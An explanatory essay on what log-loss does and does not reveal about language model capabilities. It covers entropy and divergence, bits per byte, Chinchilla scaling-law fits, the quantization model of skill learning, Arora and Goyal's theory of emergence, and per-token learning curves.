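# What log-loss can and cannot reveal about the capabilities of language models

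## What is log-loss, and what does a value of it mean?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. Log-loss scores the model's prediction of a token as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The score is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows as the probability falls. Researchers also call log-loss negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy loss when they mean its average.

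Developers also use log-loss to train models. During pretraining, the training program goes through billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. It computes the log-loss on each next token and changes the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) slightly to lower it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually follow this with post-training, in which they train the model further on instructions, worked solutions or rewards to turn it into an assistant or a coding agent. Most published loss figures are for base models, although the public mostly uses post-trained ones.

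A model can memorise text from its training, so researchers prefer to measure loss on held-out text, which is text not used in training. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a set of 18,523 documents that includes web pages, books, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and code. Outsiders can't be sure what text a public model was trained on. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) therefore uses web pages from an August 2026 crawl to reduce overlap with the training data.

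### From one token to a whole text

Take the sentence "She poured tea into the cup", with invented probabilities and one token per word.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| poured | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| tea | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| into | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| cup | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The total is 15.65 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, about one in 6.25 million, and minus the logarithm of that product is again 15.65: logarithms turn the product into a sum. Dividing by six gives the average, 2.61 nats per token. For a held-out text of T tokens the aggregate loss is the same calculation at length:

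aggregate loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln q(token i | all tokens before i)

where q stands for the model's probability. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Here it is about 13.6, which means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had chosen at every step among 13.6 equally likely tokens.

The word "poured" accounts for 40% of the total because few people could have guessed it. Because log-loss uses a logarithm, a change in loss depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities, not the difference. Raising the probability of "poured" from 0.002 to 0.004 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, the same amount as raising the probability of "the" from 0.5 to 1.

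### Entropy plus divergence

Even a perfect predictor would pay something for "poured", since the beginning of the sentence does not settle what comes next. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in a given context and q for the model's. The expected log-loss is the cross-entropy of the two, and adding and subtracting the logarithm of p splits it:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

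The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which depends only on p. Its average over contexts is the irreducible loss. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Its average over contexts is the excess loss.

Suppose that after some opening "tea" follows 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that assigns them 70% and 30% has an expected loss of 0.61 nats, all of it entropy. If the model assigns 90% and 10%, the expected loss rises to 0.76, of which 0.15 is divergence, and at 50% each it is 0.69. No other pair of probabilities gives a lower expected loss than the true one. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives the standard definition, under which a rule is proper if the expected score is best when the forecast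 matches the distribution of the data, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the probability assigned to the correct token, for example, a model would do best by putting 100% on "tea", even though "coffee" follows 30% of the time.

Log-loss is one of several strictly proper scoring rules. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) trains language models with two others, the Brier and spherical scores, but notes that only log-loss is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what occurred. The others need the whole distribution, which is infeasible to compute over all possible texts, so the paper had to adapt them first. That a rule is strictly proper means that reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score, but it doesn't show how much a model knows.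 For example, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues remark that a predictor that ignores the context and always returns the overall frequency of each token is perfectly calibrated (its probabilities match how often it is right) but has an enormous excess loss.

In practice, we can measure only the sum of entropy and divergence. Held-out text shows which token came next, but not how probable each possible token was. We can't estimate those probabilities by counting continuations, because a context of several hundred tokens almost never recurs. A measured average of 0.76 nats could therefore come from a poor model of predictable text or a perfect model of less predictable text.

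Part of the excess loss can be measured. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pool the predictions of models of similar size, which in some families differ only in the random seed of the training run. The pool has a lower loss than its members have on average, and the difference must be excess loss, because pooling cannot remove entropy. This method does not detect errors that the members share. Disagreement within the public model families shrank slowly with size, as a power of the parameter count with exponents between 0.118 and 0.200. The excess loss from shared errors seemed to shrink faster, but to estimate it, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues first had to assume a value for the irreducible loss.

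### Nats, bits and bytes

Log-loss is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the tea sentence's loss of 15.65 nats is 22.6 bits. That is also roughly the length of the shortest message from which a receiver with the same model could reconstruct the sentence. Ordinary storage takes 216 bits for its 27 characters, and a model with lower loss would compress the sentence even further.

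A loss per token only means something for a given tokenizer. Suppose one model scores 2.0 nats per token with a tokenizer whose tokens average 4.4 bytes, and another scores 1.7 nats with tokens of 3.6 bytes. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.5, so the second looks clearly better. But it makes more predictions to get through the same page, each of them a smaller step. The remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which no tokenizer can change:

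bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (nats per token / 0.693)

This gives 0.66 for the first model and 0.68 for the second, so the second model predicts worse even though its loss per token is lower. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) uses the same method but divides by the number of words to get a perplexity per word, which is easier to picture.

Bits per byte makes losses comparable across models with different tokenizers, but it scores the model and tokenizer together, so a difference of 0.02 could come from either. Many papers call the measure independent of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) correctly objects that it depends on the tokenizer through both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits per token, the latter of which also depends on the model. This hardly matters to someone choosing between two finished systems, but it matters a good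 deal to someone who wants to attribute the difference to the network.

Log-losses can also be compared only when they are measured on the same text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla, a model from the AI laboratory DeepMind, scored 0.337 bits per byte on computer code, 0.667 on web pages and 1.111 on a collection of mathematics exercises. A value such as 0.6 bits per byte therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing what text it was measured on.

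### The scaling law and its floor

Chinchilla came out of an attempt to predict loss before paying for a large training run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The form follows from splitting the loss in three. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the irreducible part. The second term is what the best possible network with N parameters would lose beyond that, and the third is the further cost of having made a single pass over a limited amount of data. They found E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. (For the measurements themselves they used a smoothed training loss in place of a held-out one. Their runs used fewer tokens than the corpus held, which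 makes it an unbiased estimate.)

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same computation, but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the coefficients to more decimal places, the formula gives a loss of 1.693 + 0.053 + 0.221 = 1.967 nats per token for a model with Gopher's parameter and token counts, and 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921 for one with Chinchilla's. Having fewer parameters raises the second term slightly, but training on more tokens lowers the third term by more. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two models on a test collection, Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of it.

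To check the 1.69, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the published figure by reading each loss from the colour of its dot, then repeated the fit. They obtained E = 1.817, with a standard error of 0.03, against 1.693 in the original. The original optimiser had stopped too early because the program averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which one of the original lead authors confirmed. The same fault made the confidence intervals on the exponent for dividing computation between parameters and data so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check from the published figure and found that interval more than forty times too narrow, though the advice to scale parameters and data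 together still holds.

The two fits put the minimum achievable loss at 1.69 and 1.82 nats. For a model of Chinchilla's size, they predict similar total losses of 1.92 and 1.97, less than 3% apart. But the excess loss above the minimum is 0.23 nats in the original fit and 0.16 in the second, so the original fit places the model almost 50% further from the minimum. The standard error of 0.03 doesn't account for this kind of discrepancy, because it assumes the formula is correct.

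Later work makes the floor look even less certain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other coefficients that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. Far beyond the range of the data, these fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) similarly reports that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grows.

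Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew repeated samples of 128 small runs and got very different values of E from them. They also show how this affects the choice between two places to put the normalisation layers in a network. The design that was worse at every size they tested would eventually overtake the other if each had its own E, but not if both shared one. They recommend trusting the law near the data.

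The estimate of the irreducible loss, E, also depends on the formula fitted. On computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds a substantial E with the Chinchilla form and almost none with another form called Farseer. It leans towards Farseer, arguing that a long enough prefix occurs only once in a corpus and so has only one continuation. This argument seems flawed, because such a prefix has one continuation in that corpus even if its author could have written others, and the irreducible loss on new text depends on everything the author could have written.

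"The entropy of English" may not even be a single number. In the 1950s Claude Shannon had people guess texts letter by letter and concluded that the uncertainty per character levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, uses language models instead of people and finds that in many kinds of text the uncertainty is still falling at 10,000 characters. The irreducible loss therefore depends on how much context the model receives. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) adds that entropy estimates converge so slowly that nobody can yet tell a true limit from an effect of finite samples.

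Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, working with recent web text, therefore use a range of 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte (0.38 to 0.48 bits), with a central value of 0.317 nats (0.46 bits). *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives a rough figure of five characters per token, which puts the two Chinchilla estimates at 0.49 and 0.52 bits per character. The closeness of these numbers is mildly reassuring, although they need not agree because the texts differ.

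Uncertainty about the irreducible loss E doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same text. E is the same for both models and cancels when we subtract one loss from the other, so a gap of 0.05 nats in loss is also a gap of 0.05 nats in excess loss. The uncertainty does affect a claim that some model has closed 90% of the distance to perfect prediction, because the total distance depends on E and is mostly a guess.

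### Scoring text and producing it

Log-loss measures how well a model predicts text that already exists. When a program scores the tea sentence, it gives the model the true prefix at every step. If the model gives "coffee" most of the probability after "poured", its loss on "tea" is high, but it still predicts the next word from "She poured tea". When a model writes, nothing replaces its choice with the true word. The choice becomes part of the prefix, and everything after depends on it. Capability, meaning what a model can do when it must produce or choose the answer itself, shows only in this second situation.

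The total log-loss on an answer, converted back into a probability, is exactly the chance that the model would write that answer word for word if it sampled each token from its own probabilities. If the answer is correct, this chance is a lower bound on the model's success rate when it samples that way, but the bound is often too low to be useful. For example, a 200-token solution with a log-loss of 0.1 nats per token has a probability of about two in a billion, yet the same model may solve the problem nearly every time in other words. Any correct answer passes a test of capability, while log-loss measures only the probability of the reference answer.

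The opposite failure is harder to detect from the loss. Once a model makes a mistake that no careful writer would make, it is working from a kind of context that rarely appears in held-out text. The average loss therefore tells us very little about whether the model will notice the mistake or build on it. Lourie and colleagues, who rely on loss for most of their argument, concede that a better loss does not always mean better capability.

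## How much can a single skill move the average loss?

The aggregate loss is an average over tokens, so a skill can lower it only through the tokens that the skill helps to predict:

fall in aggregate loss = share of tokens that need the skill × average fall in log-loss on those tokens

Suppose one token in 10,000 needs a certain skill, such as adding two numbers just given in the text. When a model learns the skill, its log-loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 0.5, which means the probability it assigns to the correct token rises from 0.7% to 61%. The average loss over all tokens falls by 4.5/10,000, or 0.00045 nats.

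A fall of that size is hard to notice, because training runs that differ only by chance often end further apart. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trace the noise in measured losses to the order of the training data, the parameters' random starting values and the limited size of the held-out text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three separately drawn pools of a billion tokens. The standard deviation of the loss across the pools was between 0.00021 and 0.00318 nats, depending on the training settings, and 0.00075 at the best batch size. In three of the four settings it was larger than the effect of the skill. A spread like this is enough to hide one rare skill, although *Straight to Zero* (2025) calls the variation between runs "remarkably low", which is fair if the aim is to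 compare training recipes.

Making that 70-billion-parameter network about 1.6% larger would lower the loss by the same 0.00045 nats, according to the original Chinchilla formula. About a hundred such skills would add up to the 0.046-nat gap that the formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla.

A larger test set would not help much. Ajroldi and colleagues measure loss on 838 million held-out tokens, of which about 84,000 would need a one-in-10,000 skill. A fall of 4.5 nats on those tokens would be easy to see if we knew which they were, but averaging it with the other 99.99% of the text hides it.

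The same formula also shows that the average loss alone can't identify what a model learned. A fall of 0.01 nats in the average may be a fall of 0.01 on every token, or a fall of 1 nat on one token in a hundred and no change elsewhere. It may also be a fall of 0.10 on half of the tokens and a rise of 0.08 on the other half. If no token got worse, at most 1% of tokens can have improved by a full nat, since otherwise the average would have fallen further. But some tokens nearly always get worse, and then this limit doesn't hold. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes that averaging throws away information about later performance on tasks, and trains a separate network to forecast that performance from the losses on individual tokens.

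### Skills learned in order of frequency

If single skills move the average so little, it is natural to ask whether the smooth fall of the loss could consist of nothing but such small steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show that it could. They assume that what a model learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta and which can be facts, rules or skills. A model either has a unit or lacks it, and it acquires the units in order of how much each one lowers the loss. They also assume that the share of tokens that need the k-th unit follows a power law:

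p(k) = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

Here α is a positive number and ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. In the simplest version each token needs exactly one unit, and its expected log-loss is b before the model learns the unit and a afterwards. The expected loss of a model that has learned the first n units is then

L(n) = a + (b − a) × Σ p(k) over all k > n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(1+α)) × n^−α

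The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. Each unit lowers the loss in a single step of (b − a) × p(k), which is the share-times-improvement formula, but the loss above the floor a falls as a smooth power of n. Michaud and colleagues also let a and b differ between units, and still found exact or approximate power laws under a range of such assumptions.

For α = 0.4, the value in their simulations, the formula gives the following figures.

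| Units learned | Tokens that need the latest unit | Tokens whose unit is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 78 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 49,000 | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 2.0% |

After a model has learned 1,000 units, one token in twenty still has a high loss, but no single unlearned unit accounts for more than one token in 49,000. Progress looks continuous because so many rare units remain.

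Michaud and colleagues suppose that every unit takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of units grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. They also suppose that a model needs a fixed number of examples of a unit to learn it. A corpus of D tokens holds about D × p(k) examples of unit k, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The parameter exponent of 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula would imply a data exponent of 0.25, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.28. Their optimiser stopped too early, though, so I would not put much weight on the close agreement.

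The derivation yields a power law for the loss because it assumes one in the data, which leaves the question of why the data would follow one. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) also looks to the data, attributing scaling laws to features of natural data that get steadily rarer rather than to anything special about neural networks. Supporting this claim would require measuring how often real skills occur. Michaud and colleagues attempted this with the smallest model in the public Pythia family. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose losses would change the parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numbered sequence.

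When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of −1.24 on logarithmic axes. They had expected −1.08, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This is a weak test, because they calculated the expected slope from a power law for the mean loss with no floor (exponent 0.083), while the derivation concerns the loss above the floor. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, which allows for a floor, gives an expected slope of −1.34, and the measurement fits that just as well.

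### Sixty-four parity tasks

An artificial problem provides the clearest demonstration that sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. In a parity task, the network receives a string of ones and zeros and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being given the positions. If it has identified only some of these positions, it does no better than chance, so there is little room for partial knowledge.

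Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat trained a small network on 64 such tasks at once in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (September 2026). Each task depended on its own pair of positions from a pool of 32, and another 32 positions were irrelevant to every task. Every example was labeled with its task. The r-th most common task appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/r, so the most common task made up 21% of the examples and the rarest 0.33%.

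The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped sharply, at a different time for each task. The weighted mean of the 64 losses fell smoothly, over a period 22.6 times as long as the drop on a typical task. The network had learned all 64 tasks by step 13,700. Solving the rarest task takes the loss on that task from 0.69 nats to almost zero but lowers the mean by only 0.0023 nats.

Michaud and colleagues had seen the same pattern with 500 parity tasks, and *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) analyzes such a system mathematically. Minniti and colleagues also examined the order of learning. More common tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. In four repeats, with new random seeds or with the frequencies reassigned among the tasks, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. Frequency matters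 a lot, but it doesn't fully determine the order, even among tasks designed to be equally hard.

They therefore propose that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by its frequency. A further experiment shows how one skill can wait for another. In it, each task combined two parities, one of its own and one that it shared with seven other tasks. On the task that they single out, the network found the private parity by step 750, and the loss then stayed near half a bit until it found the shared one at step 12,550. Someone who watched only that task would have seen nearly 12,000 steps without progress, followed by a sudden success. (This was a single run.)

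These results show that the average loss can fall smoothly even when a network learns individual tasks abruptly. They can't show that language models learn this way, because the experimenters designed the tasks to be all-or-nothing. The evidence for the power law was also weaker than the evidence for the staggered drops in loss on individual tasks. In separate experiments on larger sets of parity tasks, the exponents for network size came within 6% of the prediction, but those for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which stretch of training was used for the fit.

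On real text, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves over several model sizes rather than at a single one. This could still fit their theory if most tokens need many units, but they concede that a gradual process might be the simpler explanation, and they call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. More recent evidence is more favorable to discreteness. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss on a real token mostly falls within a limited stretch of training.

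### Arora and Goyal's theory

In the quantization model, we can infer from the average loss which skills a language model has, because it learns them in a fixed order. Without that order, the same average loss could come from many different sets of failures. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to recover some information about skills by assuming that each paragraph requires several of them, combined at random. Under that assumption, a language model can't fail at a large share of the skills and still get nearly all paragraphs right.

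They divide the test text into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a piece requires exactly k skills, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Connecting each piece to its skills gives a random graph, with texts on one side and skills on the other. An unspecified process then adds multiple-choice questions to each piece to test whether the model understood it. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Any reader knows that "they" means the councilmen, so a model that gives each of the two answers 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats on the question, all of it excess loss.

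A model's competence on a skill is one minus its average error on pieces of text that need the skill. To connect competence with log-loss, Arora and Goyal assume that the model's average loss on cloze questions tracks its excess loss on ordinary next-word prediction, to within a small factor such as 1.1. They call this the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption.

Now count a piece as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2. If the average question loss per piece is δ, at most a share θ = 2δ of the pieces can fail. Let α be a share of the skills (it is no longer an exponent) and β a number greater than 1, with αβ < 1. The theorem requires that there be far more pieces than skills, and that

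H(θ) + kθ × [H(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). Then, with probability close to one over the random graph, the following holds for every possible set of failed pieces that makes up a share θ of the total: at least a share 1 − α of the skills have no more than a share βθ of their pieces in the failed set. If skills and pieces differ in frequency, the same result holds with shares weighted by frequency, as long as no single piece carries much weight.

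The bracket in the condition is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability αβ and one with probability α. Multiplied by kθ, this divergence measures how unlikely it is that a given set of failed pieces has a share αβ of its lines going to only a share α of the skills. H(θ) measures how many sets of failed pieces there are to choose from. The theorem applies when the first quantity is larger than the second. Accounting for every possible set is a strength of the proof, because training may have left the model's errors in any pattern, and a simple average over skills would wrongly assume that they fall at random.

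If a model fails 10% of the pieces and each piece needs k = 8 skills, solving the condition for α = 0.2 shows that, for at least 80% of the skills, the model fails no more than 31% of the pieces that need them. Without random mixing, counting alone would give a weaker bound of 50%, since all the failures could belong to one fifth of the skills. If each piece needs 16 skills, the bound falls to 24%. If the model fails 5% of the pieces, with k = 8, it falls to about 17%.

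The best-known consequence is that lower loss extends the guarantee from single skills to combinations of them. Arora and Goyal join several pieces at random into one longer text and count it as failed if the model gets any question in it wrong. They find that when the excess loss falls by a factor of m, groups of m skills get the same guarantee that single skills had before. In the Chinchilla formula, ten times the scale roughly halves the excess loss, so a thousand times the scale would extend the guarantee from single skills to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 such groups, far more than any corpus could contain, so the model must handle most of them without having seen those skills together.

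The proof of this conclusion does not address what it takes to combine skills. It counts correct answers on texts that use all the skills in a group, but different parts of a joined text may use different skills. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) builds a related graph in which a model can acquire an advanced skill only after all its prerequisites, which seems closer to how people learn subjects such as mathematics.

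The result depends mostly on two assumptions, and both are open to doubt. One, Cloze Sufficiency, is that a fall in loss brings a fall in errors, which is much of what one would want to prove. To support it, Arora and Goyal show that wherever the excess loss is ε, there is a two-way question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). But answering that question only requires picking which of two long lists contains the next word, which hardly tests understanding.

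The theorem's guarantee is also weak if we take the assumption literally. The two fits of the Chinchilla formula put that model's excess loss at 0.16 and 0.23 nats per token. If the question loss is the same, θ is between 32% and 46%. With k = 8, the theorem then guarantees at best that 80% of the skills fail on no more than 82% of their pieces, and at worst it guarantees nothing. The theorem is more useful for arguing that competence improves as loss falls than for estimating how competent a model is.

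Random mixing prevents errors from concentrating on a few skills. Everyday prose may come close to random mixing, but specialised skills tend to occur together, in proofs or in program code. Arora and Goyal allow for this by dividing a corpus into several clusters, such as news, science and coding, each with its own random graph. They admit that the theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within a cluster, and the aggregate loss gives hardly any information about that when the cluster is small.

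Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem covers most skills but guarantees nothing about any particular one. In the example with 10% failures and k = 8, it gives no bound for the worst 2.7% of skills, weighted by frequency. A skill as rare as the one at the start of this section could easily fit within that 2.7%.

### Are the last reductions the most valuable?

The essayist Gwern Branwen made a well-known argument that the small size of these effects is a reason for optimism about further training. It appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his response to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. A model begins at 8 bits per character and gets to about 5 by learning how common each letter is. Learning spelling and common words brings it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words brings it to about 2. The remaining gains are harder and require learning grammar over long distances, then consistency,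 then how the world works.

Branwen gives the example of a sentence about a girl called Janelle who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks between "he" and "she" at random incurs one bit of loss on the pronoun. The sentence has 73 characters, so the mistake adds 0.014 bits per character, consistent with his figure of under 0.02. Later mistakes, such as calling someone dead ten sentences after describing them as alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He concludes that "the last bits are deepest". Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, similarly suggests that the last few tokens a model gets wrong may determine whether it solves a hard problem.

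A hard skill that few tokens need can't change the average loss by much. If a model learns such a skill late in training, the gain will be part of a very small reduction in loss, so even a fall of 0.001 nats may reflect a useful skill.

However, a small reduction in loss may not come from a hard skill. A model can lower its loss by the same 0.00045 nats by learning the names of minor footballers, if one token in 10,000 depends on them. Or it can raise the probability of every correct token by a factor of 1.00045, for example from 0.5 to 0.5002, which no user would notice. All of these improvements are possible late in training, and they lower the loss equally.

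The last units to be learned in the quantization model are the rarest, and many rare skills are easy, such as knowing an unusual spelling, but the argument also tends to equate rarity with difficulty. If Minniti and colleagues are right that learning time depends on difficulty divided by frequency, a skill that is ten times as hard and ten times as common as another is learned at the same time. The harder skill then lowers the average loss ten times as much, if both give the same improvement on each token where they apply.

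Before GPT-3, Branwen himself found the argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. He worried that a model might learn only surface patterns and ever more facts, without learning to reason. GPT-3's abilities changed his mind, and he remarks that its scores on several standard benchmarks would not have led anyone to expect them. He says he doesn't know what a further 30% reduction in loss would bring.

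The argument is stronger at the limit, where a model predicts every text as well as a person could. Some people have gone further and claimed that perfect prediction would bring every ability. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) describes and disputes their reasoning, which is that a model that completes "5 + 4 =" correctly must know arithmetic, so one that completes everything correctly must know everything. The best prediction of a text is whatever its author would have written, which is usually right for a simple sum and usually wrong for an unsolved research problem.

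It is also unclear at what loss the limit would begin. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and asked how anyone could deny that a model with a loss below that truly understands everything. Two years later Chinchilla scored 0.667 bits per byte on web pages, but it clearly could not replace a human writer. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from other texts, but it is a good reason not to tie an ability to a particular loss.

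## What do the losses on single tokens show?

Researchers can look for skills that are too rare to move the aggregate loss by examining the loss on each token separately. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher can choose a fixed set of tokens from held-out text and measure every checkpoint's loss on each token, given the text that precedes it. The results form a table with one row per token and one column per checkpoint. Each row is the learning curve for one token, and the mean of the rows is the usual smooth curve of the aggregate loss.

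A token here means a single occurrence in its context. The word "the" may occur thousands of times, and researchers record the loss on each occurrence separately because some are much easier to predict than others. These individual losses are noisy, so researchers group them, for example by the token's position in the text, its frequency, its type or when its loss fell during training.

### Falling, flat and rising tokens

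In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed 102,350 tokens from books through the training of six OPT models, a public family with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by its probability. They called a token falling or rising if the slope was statistically significant, and stagnated if it was not and the perplexity began and ended within 5% of its average. They took stagnated tokens to be already learned.

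Most stagnated tokens were prepositions, determiners, punctuation marks and the like. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of training also stagnated in the larger models. However, tokens that had stagnated in the largest model were still improving in the smaller ones.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the perplexity of some tokens rose steadily during training. In larger models, the perplexity of these same tokens first rose and then fell. Xia and colleagues looked for a property that these tokens shared, such as part of speech or position, and found none. Their criteria left about 40% of all tokens unclassified, many because their perplexity fluctuated too much.

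A token's loss can stay flat while still high, so a flat curve doesn't show that the model has learned the token. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Rho-1* and separated tokens whose loss stayed high from those whose loss stayed low. They trained TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion more tokens from mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they recorded the loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens, and they again fitted a line to each token's losses.

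| Course of the token loss | Criterion | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fitted line drops by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Stays low | Change of at most 0.2, final loss no higher than the mean | 51% |
| Stays high | Change of at most 0.2, final loss above the mean | 11% |
| Rises | Fitted line climbs by more than 0.2 | 12% |

About a quarter of the tokens thus accounted for most of the improvement, while an eighth got noticeably worse. The exact shares mean little, because they depend on the threshold and on how much the model had already learned. Lin and colleagues call the tokens whose loss fell "high to low", but even a fall from 6.0 to 5.7 counts. They suggest that the tokens whose loss stays high are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make that loss irreducible. The loss curve alone can't confirm this, because loss also stays high on tokens that the model could learn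 but hasn't yet.

They then trained only on tokens that seemed useful. They scored every token in the corpus with a reference model trained on half a billion tokens of selected and synthetic mathematics. At each step, TinyLlama learned only from the 60% of tokens on which its loss most exceeded the reference model's. Its average accuracy on nine sets of mathematics and science questions reached 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text, but its loss on the unselected tokens rose considerably. Some of the gain probably came from the reference model's training data, which resembled the test questions more than web pages do. Still, the experiment shows that a model can get better at a task while its loss rises on a large share of tokens.

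### The time at which a token is learned

A straight line can show that a token's loss fell, but not when it fell. Wang and colleagues wanted to know when, to help explain why the aggregate loss follows a power law. They considered three possible causes: the training procedure might produce the power law, each token's loss might follow its own power law, or the model might learn different tokens at different times.

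To compare these, they repeated a training run with different random seeds and looked at the same tokens in each run. A given token's loss fell at about the same time every time, which counts against the training procedure as the cause. The individual curves did not look like power laws either. They stayed on a high plateau, dropped within a limited stretch of training and stayed on a lower plateau afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to every token:

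token loss at time a ≈ final level + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Here Δ is the size of the drop and λ its sharpness, while τ is the midpoint of the drop, which they call the learning time. The middle 80% of the drop takes place within 2.2/λ of the learning time. The fit also allows a negative Δ, for tokens whose loss rises.

The speed at which the fitted loss falls is a bell-shaped pulse. It peaks at τ and has an area of Δ. When they sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and shifted each group's average pulse to a common centre, the pulses had nearly the same shape. That allowed them to replace every token's own pulse with one average pulse g:

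speed of fall of the aggregate loss at time a ≈ Σ over τ of (share of tokens with learning time τ) × g(a − τ)

Suppose 1% of the tokens have learning times between steps 50,000 and 60,000, and the loss on each drops by 0.8 nats, close to the median the researchers measured. The aggregate loss then falls by about 0.008 nats over those steps. If the share of tokens not yet learned shrinks as a power of time, so does the loss above its floor. The quantization model has the same structure, but it assumes a distribution of skills, whereas the researchers measured learning times.

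They tested the formula along three axes.

| What varied | Model size | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion | 1 main run, 2 more for comparing tokens |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Size of the model | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion each | 60 |

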